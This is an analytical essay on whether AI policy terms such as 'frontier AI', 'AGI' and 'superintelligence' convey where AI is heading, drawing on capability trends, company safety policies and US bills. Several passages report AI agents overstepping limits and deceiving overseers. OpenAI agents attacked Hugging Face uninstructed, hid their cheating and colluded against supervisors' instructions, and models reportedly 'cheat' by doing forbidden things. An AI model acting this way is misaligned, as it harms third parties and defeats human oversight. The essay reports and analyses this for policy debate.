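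Institutions could also have prepared the ground. ControlAI's statement relies on a government promise of binding regulation, so somebody had already persuaded a party or a minister to make one. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, has since published research on models that "cheat" by doing things their instructions forbid, and Mondaq discusses this research alongside the proposed ban. A lawmaker who doubts campaigners may believe a government laboratory. That credibility is an achievement of the moderate approach, but it comes more from the testing than from the word "frontier", which has never been in the institute's name.

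Researchers could separate the effect of the milder term from that of rising AI capabilities by comparing lawmakers who had worked on frontier AI policy with similar ones who had not. If the term made people receptive, the first group should have signed more readily when ControlAI approached them. Researchers could also compare legislatures where hardly anyone used the term.

To measure the effect of the words themselves, a campaign could randomly assign politicians to receive an invitation about either "superintelligence" and "extinction" or "frontier AI" and "catastrophic risk", with half getting each version. It would then count how many agreed to meet, how many signed the same statement afterwards, and how many later voted for a relevant measure. This would include the politicians who refuse to meet, who are missing from ControlAI's figures, but it would only show how today's politicians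 respond. For 2023, the useful evidence would be emails and minutes from the spring and summer showing that an official refused a meeting, or dropped an objection, because of what somebody had called the technology.

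## Can a term tied to today's best models describe where AI is heading?

ControlAI's accounts suggest that two years of official talk about frontier AI taught most lawmakers little about loss of control. The way governments defined the term may be part of the reason. The British government's definition for the Bletchley summit compared models with "today's most advanced models", and "today" means whatever day someone applies the definition. The term therefore refers to different models over time without indicating how capable they are, just as "the world's tallest building" has referred to many buildings without indicating their height.

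A term whose meaning moves with the best models is useful in a rule. A duty to test frontier models would have covered GPT-4 in 2023 and would cover its successors now, without amendment. By contrast, American officials had to keep revising their definition of a "high-performance computer" because it set a fixed performance threshold.

The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, still takes this approach in its November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It defines frontier AI by its capabilities, sets no threshold for computing power and expects the boundary to move. Its definition also covers agents and robots built on the leading models, and the boundary depends partly on the tools and permissions these systems have. By that definition, a company could advance the frontier by giving an existing model more tools or permissions, without training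 a new one.

### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

The models called "frontier AI" can change greatly while the term stays the same, as measurements by the evaluation organisation METR show. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

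In three years, the time horizon of a "frontier model" grew at least 274-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours or more. That is a little over eight doublings, or one about every four and a half months.

The ratio is rough. The two figures come from different editions of METR's data, and between them, in March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview, which is at that limit, is a lower bound, and the true ratio could be much larger. Time horizons also measure performance on particular tasks, mostly in software, rather than danger.

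An official who compared each leading model only with the one before it would have seen much smaller changes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so the minimum for Mythos Preview was only a third longer. The relative definition encourages this comparison because its standard is always the latest models.

### An end point, a rate and a place to stop

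The relative definition has no end point. It covered a model that could help a programmer for a few minutes, and it would also cover a superintelligence if nobody had built anything better. Someone who hears that a government has a frontier AI policy can't tell from the term whether officials expect companies to stop at better office software or continue until machines outperform people at everything.

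The definition also doesn't include a rate of change, so the same model meets it on any given day whether time horizons double every year or every month. But the rate matters a great deal to whoever has to apply the definition. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Suppose a regulator takes six months to test the best model and write a rule for it. By the time the rule was ready, the best model's time horizon would have almost doubled at the slower pace and quadrupled at the faster one.

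The word "exponential" conveys the speed of AI's growth, unlike "frontier," which in the relative sense only describes a model's position among its rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

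A model's rank among its competitors is also a poor guide to what a government should do about it. The best model of 2023 might only have needed testing, while the best model of some later year might be too dangerous to build, yet both would count as frontier models. A model loses that label when competitors overtake it, even though it is no safer than before. A government could therefore test every frontier model thoroughly without ever deciding what result would make it tell a company to stop building one.

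### Drawing the line by danger or by computation

The danger-based definition in the 2023 white paper partly closes this last gap. It depends on the harm a model could do, so a model can't leave the class just because a competitor releases a better one. When a model enters the class, officials have a reason to worry besides how it ranks against other models.

Anderljung and colleagues called the class "a dynamic category" because a model might stop qualifying as society improved its defences or learned more about the risks. For example, a model that is good at breaking into hospital computers becomes less dangerous once hospitals repair the flaws it exploits. Such a drop in danger is a better reason for a model to leave the class than a rival's release of a more capable model.

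But the danger-based definition marks where special rules should begin, and development may continue well past that point. The white paper's possible responses to a risk assessment ranged from releasing a model without restrictions to not releasing it at all, and the definition doesn't determine which one applies. It also groups the risk of a very large cyberattack with the risk of human extinction. Nor does it indicate how quickly models are approaching or passing the point where the rules begin.

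A fixed computation threshold, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California's SB 53 uses to define a "frontier model", gives a constant reference point, which the other definitions lack. Anyone with the figures can work out when the first model crossed it and how many have crossed it since, which gives at least a rough idea of the rate. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well newer models do on standard tests.

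The researchers also noticed that a company could publish a model trained just below the threshold, and somebody else could then train it further until the total exceeded the threshold. To close this loophole, they suggested minimum rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

A computation threshold can also serve different policies. President Biden's order used one to trigger reports to the government, while Andrea Miotti wanted to use one for a ban.

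The white paper's alternative, a line set by the best model already shown to be safe, would have given officials a better warning. That line moves only after testing, so if companies build models faster than evaluators can clear them, more and more models fall under the rules. Under the relative definition, the line moves whether or not anyone has tested the models.

### Frontier language about AI that builds AI

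Writers have nevertheless used frontier language to discuss the direction and speed of AI development, beginning with the white paper itself. Anderljung and colleagues thought that frontier models would probably need stricter standards in future, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. They also suggested that developers could wait to start training until they reached certain safety and security milestones. These practices would limit how far the frontier could advance at once and set conditions for advancing it. They acknowledged that such practices were at an early stage.

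*Coordinated Pausing*, another early proposal for frontier developers, links pauses to evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that "AGI labs" should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The proposal mostly uses "frontier" rather than "AGI", but both it and the survey include a point at which companies should pause development.

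Companies then wrote some of these ideas into their own safety policies. Twelve companies had published one by August 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some of the policies set thresholds for automated AI research, which would make recursive self-improvement possible.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It would reach the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

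Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 also defined a threshold by speed, measured as growth in "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective computation had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it could help compress two years of such growth into one, a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

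These policies include a rate and, in OpenAI's case, a level at which work should stop, both of which the relative definition lacks. But the companies set these rules themselves and can revise a threshold as they get close to it.

Some of the rules would also be hard to apply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from the principle that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval, but notes that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. An engineer could technically satisfy the rule by approving a thousand changes a day without understanding them. The paper's first recommendation is therefore that frontier developers keep a thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI takes over that work. It also recommends tools to detect when AI agents inside a company seriously misuse its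 computing power.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best evidence that frontier language can convey where AI is heading is an open letter published on 28 July 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatories from the leading AI companies. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah among them.

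The letter "Pacing the Frontier" opens with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future, then says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*). Society might therefore need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter ends by asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

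These sentences describe recursive self-improvement and loss of control without using the word "superintelligence". They can do so partly because they use "frontier" as a noun rather than an adjective. In "frontier AI", the adjective picks out a group of models, and it makes no sense to pace a model. In "pace the frontier", the noun means the leading edge of an activity, which moves, so the phrase refers to pacing progress.

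*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter does not propose using them yet. This probably made the letter easier to sign, since people who disagreed about when to slow down could agree that someone should have the means to do it.

Lawmakers soon borrowed the phrase. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI safety asked the companies to work together to "pace the frontier of AI development". They wrote that such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They considered their laws the strongest state laws in the country, but still thought they were not enough.

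### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July letter by calling for an immediate slowdown. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

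Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn much more from current models, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

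This argument depends entirely on trajectory, meaning how capable models used to be, how quickly they are changing and what they might do next. It also partly supports people who used the relative sense in 2023, since it implies that the right policy depends on which models are at the frontier. However, Amodei runs a company that gains from having been allowed to continue, and Miotti would reply that the time was needed before the models became dangerous.

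In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One version would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time.

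Such a rule limits how often a new model can help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, this could happen about four times a year at most, and with a 14-day wait about 26 times. A two-week wait would make little difference until companies were producing new generations within weeks. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last, so a complete speed limit would also need something like the white paper's standard against large jumps.

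Neither of Amodei's essays proposes stopping AI development. He wrote that pausing it was infeasible and undesirable, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Common Dreams contrasts this with the position of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". Casar identifies a kind of AI that nobody should build, whereas "pace the frontier" is about how fast development should proceed.

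Writers who want to say where AI is heading usually have to add another term. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* uses "frontier labs" for the companies and "superintelligent systems" for what they might build. It raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement. The two terms work well together there, and "frontier" doesn't hide what the companies might build.

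### Where the omission lies

People have used the word "frontier" to write about acceleration, loss of control and stopping, so the word is not the main problem. The relative definition leaves these topics out, but a definition only has to identify what a rule covers. A traffic law's definition of a motor vehicle, for example, doesn't include the speed limit. Officials could discuss the trajectory in the text around the definition, and sometimes did. In 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* discussion paper acknowledged that the models' capabilities had "appeared faster than we expected".

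The more serious omission is in government policies. Britain tested frontier models without announcing what test result would require a company to stop, and the American process of 2026 is voluntary and measures only cyber capabilities. Even with a moving definition, governments can set limits in advance. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down. But in its assessment of 24 countries, based on public information through August 2026, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

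The relative definition probably made this omission easier to miss. A government that tests the newest models always appears up to date, so nobody has to ask how far those models have come since testing began. Safety advocates who complain that the term concealed their fears have a point, though the concealment need not have been deliberate. Legislators could keep the definition and still address the problem by specifying in the same law which test results would require a company to stop training.

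## Are "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague for policy?

A law that tells AI companies when to stop has to describe what they must not build. Even people who worry about the technology find the seemingly obvious terms, "AGI" and "superintelligence", hard to define. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI complained in 2023 that "AGI" sounded specific although he didn't really know what it meant, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described both terms as nebulous three years later. If nobody can turn them into a workable legal definition, officials had a good reason besides tact to prefer "frontier AI". Members of the US Congress have since tested whether this can be done by writing "superintelligence" into two bills, one to study it and one to ban it.

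### Bostrom's standard

Under Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition, a superintelligence has to be "much smarter" than the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. This standard is so high that an AI that outdid every mathematician but negotiated no better than a good diplomat would probably not meet it. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

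His definition works well for systems far below or far above the threshold for superintelligence, but less well for those near it, because he did not specify how much smarter "much" is or how anyone would measure wisdom. He didn't need that precision to estimate when such machines might arrive, but a prosecutor would need it to enforce a law that used his definition.

### A bill to look for superintelligence

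Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress on 29 September 2025. Under their bill, an AI is an "artificial superintelligence" if it has all of the following traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can make a device or program work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
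- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The senators' definition of superintelligence in effect describes an AGI that people might be unable to control. It requires much less intelligence than Bostrom's, because a system only has to match people, not the best people in each field, and only in "most" domains. But it also requires autonomy and the ability to escape control, which Bostrom left out. A brilliant machine that only answered questions could therefore meet his definition but not the senators'. The reverse might be true of a machine about as capable as an ordinary person that ran by itself and rewrote its own code.

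Their definition contains several loose terms, including "most", "potentially" and "plausibly", but this matters little because companies' duties depend instead on the amount of computation used in training. Anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a better definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

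The bill uses "superintelligence" in its instructions to the officials who run the programme. They would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and propose what the government should do if that seemed likely, "including potential nationalization". Officials can start with an imprecise definition and refine it as results come in, since the bill requires them to update their plan at least once a year. A poor definition would weaken their report to Congress, but it would not send anyone to prison. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and for including nationalisation as an option.

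The vaguest term in the bill is arguably "loss-of-control scenario". It has seven alternative meanings, one of which is an AI system deviating from rules set by its designers or operators. That would include a shop's chatbot giving a customer an unauthorised discount. Of the older concerns, "loss of control" survived best in official documents, but the bill's definition covers trivial faults as well as disasters.

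S. 2938 shows that legislators can use "superintelligence" in a bill about testing, but not that such a bill can pass. The Senate referred the bill to the commerce committee on the day senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no later action as of June 2026.

### A bill to ban it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar needed a more exact definition because their bill, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September, would make superintelligence illegal. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

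Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the day of the announcement, defined the banned technology as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Much of this wording is identical to that of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so the drafters probably borrowed it. But they dropped two of that bill's three required traits, autonomy and self-modification, and replaced "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range".

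The result is very close to the usual definition of AGI and hardly defines superintelligence. Read literally, the summary's ban on superintelligence would have covered AGI, which is much less advanced and which several companies were openly trying to build.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on the same day, gave a different version. It referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", a phrase that excludes systems that only match it. It also covered systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, however intelligent they were.

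By 23 September the wording had become narrower, dropping "match" and replacing "a broad range" with "most". The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, also reported that the definition requires a system to exceed human cognitive ability (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times).

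All these versions have an alternative test that doesn't compare AI with people. In the summary, the ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The later release keeps "overthrowing" but drops "undermining", which could have described a system that was merely good at political propaganda. Like the danger-based sense of "frontier AI", this test depends on the harm a system could do. It is also very hard to apply, since no evaluator can safely check whether a model could overthrow a government.

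### GPT-6 Astra and the threshold for AGI

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the same day that Astra could qualify as AGI.

Part of the evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gave Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

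The foundation produced both scores in its own tests on the same day. The tests differed in their harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what information the model receives and retains. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

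OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the test had become too easy to measure further progress. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Next Web objected in a headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

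These people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about AGI. They may differ on whether a model should get credit for what it does with specially designed software around it, or on whether any set of puzzles can show general intelligence. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A perfect score on one benchmark can't establish that, because somebody may devise a harder one. It also can't establish AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because that definition concerns economically valuable work.

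Brockman's company benefits from the impression that it has built AGI, and ARC Prize benefits from continued demand for its tests, so neither is a disinterested judge. But they could disagree in good faith, because "AGI" has several reasonable definitions and Astra meets some of them but not others.

For many policies, it wouldn't matter whether a model counts as AGI. The Government Office for Science argued in 2023 that a model's capabilities can be dangerous either way. The classification would matter a great deal, however, under a ban that defines prohibited systems in much the same way as AGI.

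### Would the ban have covered Astra?

It probably would under the summary's wording. Models of Astra's generation write software, translate, solve mathematical problems and answer medical questions at least as well as most people, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range. If Brockman was right about AGI, the case is stronger. The phrase "can easily be modified" would also help the prosecutor, because adding memory-management software to a model looks like an easy modification. On that reading, Astra's relevant score on ARC-AGI-3 is 99.9%, close enough to the human result to count as a match.

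Under the 23 September wording, the same score would not help the prosecutor. People can solve every environment, so a model can match them on this benchmark but not exceed them. The prosecutor would also have to show that Astra beats people in more than half of all domains, and there is no agreed list of domains. A lawyer for OpenAI could count mathematics as one domain and list dozens of others, such as comforting a patient or running a meeting, in which Astra's superiority is doubtful.

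Neither version specifies which humans to compare against. Astra may exceed an average adult in most intellectual tasks, since an average adult can't program or read a contract in five languages. It is much less likely to exceed a specialist in each field. Bostrom avoided this problem by specifying the best human brains as the comparison.

| Definition | Level required | Breadth | Would Astra meet it? |
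|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter than the best human brains | Practically every field | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Matches or exceeds people, works autonomously and could escape control by changing itself | Most domains or tasks | Doubtful, and depends partly on how well it can modify itself |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people | A broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
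| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds people | Most domains | Arguable if "people" means average adults, and unlikely if it means specialists |

These judgments concern only the comparison with people, and a court might see them differently. But the two Sanders–Casar versions would have very different practical effects. The bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. Under the earlier wording, this could have included Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release. Under the later wording, Astra would more likely fall under the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI, and OpenAI could apply for approval once the agency had written its rules.

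The pause suggests that Sanders and Casar did not intend the permanent ban to cover the best models of 2026, because the pause would then have had little left to apply to. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless, so they might have read even the summary's wording as aimed at something beyond Astra. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

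A supporter of the ban could still defend the broader wording. If a system far smarter than people would be impossible to control, a law that applies only after somebody builds it comes too late. Banning systems that merely match people would be safer, and an unclear boundary might help by making companies keep their distance from it. But this argument supports a ban on AGI, and the ban's sponsors would then have to defend that policy to people who thought they were supporting a ban on superintelligence.

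The bill also takes a more practical approach to starting early. It bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for these abilities without defining superintelligence. The list closely resembles the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues used to define frontier AI three years earlier, so people using the older term "superintelligence" arrived at much the same tests.

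The bill may also cover far more than superintelligence. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. If that counts as an ability to deceive humans, the bill would make some 2026 models illegal whether or not they exceeded anyone's intelligence.

Some people close to the technology were content with the bill's terminology. The Associated Press names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". His quoted objection was to the policy, not to the word "superintelligence", which he used himself.

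### "Super Intelligence" for all AI

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. The executive branch must also stop acknowledging the old terms "in any applicable setting".

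The full text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the new term on the grounds that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field seventy years ago and do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence. A White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the same reason.

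Trump's own explanation was mostly about how the words sound. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said that "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake" and that "super" sounded much better, Common Dreams reported. He later compared "artificial intelligence" to "fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Hindustan Times adds that he also wanted to improve the reputation of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The order doesn't mention public opinion, but this motive would fit Trump's remarks.

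Trump said openly that he chose his term for its connotations. Nobody who chose "frontier AI" in 2023 left such a plain statement, so that term's defenders and critics have had to infer that it was picked for the same reason. Trump's is therefore the best-documented case of an official choosing an AI term for its sound, and he moved towards the word that advisers had expected officials to find embarrassing.

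His order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that Congress gave "artificial intelligence" in a federal law enacted in January 2021 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Business Today summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Email spam filters, which have been around for decades, do this, so they now count as Super Intelligence for federal purposes. This is far from the established sense of the word, since Bostrom's definition excludes every existing system.

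The meaning of "Super Intelligence" may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the latest technology, which the order calls "today's frontier systems". If the definition covered only those systems, "Super Intelligence" would mean roughly the same as "frontier AI" in its relative sense.

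Journalists objected that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Roll Call explained it to readers, and Common Dreams said Trump seemed unaware of it. The confusion soon affected the debate about the ban. Trump had told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", apparently meaning AI in general. Casar replied the next day that superintelligence could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Trump probably hadn't meant superintelligence in that sense, although he had also said he would not rein in the technology.

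The approved vocabulary now also creates a practical problem for federal officials. Anyone using it to describe the Sanders–Casar bill has to explain that the bill would permanently ban one kind of Super Intelligence and leave most other kinds legal.

### The word without the worry

The order praises the technology's promise and presents the new name as a tribute to American innovation. It doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or any other danger. An official can evidently adopt the word without sharing the concern that once made people avoid it. Sunak, by contrast, used the word warily in 2023, to describe a danger.

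Plainer words may not make officials face the problem, as some safety advocates hope. "Superintelligence" suggested danger to people who had read Bostrom or heard a campaigner's argument, but Trump took the word as a compliment and talked about superintelligence as a race. He told the United Nations, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins."

On the day of the order, Trump also signed a safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, calls it a separate "SI accord". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The accord covers the frontier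 models that companies are building now, although its name suggests machines far smarter than people. Companies had made similar voluntary promises at Seoul in 2024 under the name "frontier AI", so the more dramatic term did not bring stricter terms of agreement.

The new name spread quickly within the American government. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, used it at the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech, and that the White House used it to describe America.gov, a new website for federal services. In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

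The new usage spread less elsewhere. When the United States and China agreed to hold talks in September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). In November the World Internet Conference was still writing about "frontier AI", and newspapers reported Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit as a limit on AI. By December the new usage seems to have been mainly one government's, and other people repeated it when they quoted that government.

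### Whether "frontier AI" is any clearer

"Frontier AI" has also caused confusion. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for advice, and in 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Some people who commented on it were confused about what "frontier" meant, two years after the term had become common in policy. Their confusion was reasonable, because governments and companies had used the term in both the relative and the danger-based sense from the start.

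California's later law, SB 53, refers to a "frontier model" and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", but both use the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That number makes the rule clear with either label.

The term "frontier AI" has one advantage over "superintelligence" in that examples already exist. A legislator can check a definition of frontier models against a list of products, see which ones it covers and correct it. Nobody can check a definition of superintelligence this way until someone has built one, and by then a ban on building it would have failed.

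Legislators can, however, check that the definition excludes the systems they want to allow. The summary's wording may ban Astra, a model already on sale, but the version of 23 September mostly avoids this problem. Sanders and Casar could make the definition clearer still by specifying that "human" means a leading specialist, listing the domains that count, and letting the new agency publish tests for them.

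How clear a word needs to be also depends on what the law does with it. If a duty to test models covers a model it shouldn't, a company wastes some time and money, whereas the same mistake in a criminal ban could send an engineer to prison. That risk is a reason to word the ban carefully, but it doesn't mean officials should have avoided the word in speeches, research programmes or instructions to an agency.

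The Sanders–Casar summary uses both "frontier AI" and "superintelligence". The new agency would "monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities and enforce the ban on superintelligence. The summary uses "frontier AI" for models that inspectors can examine today and "superintelligence" for what the inspectors are supposed to prevent.
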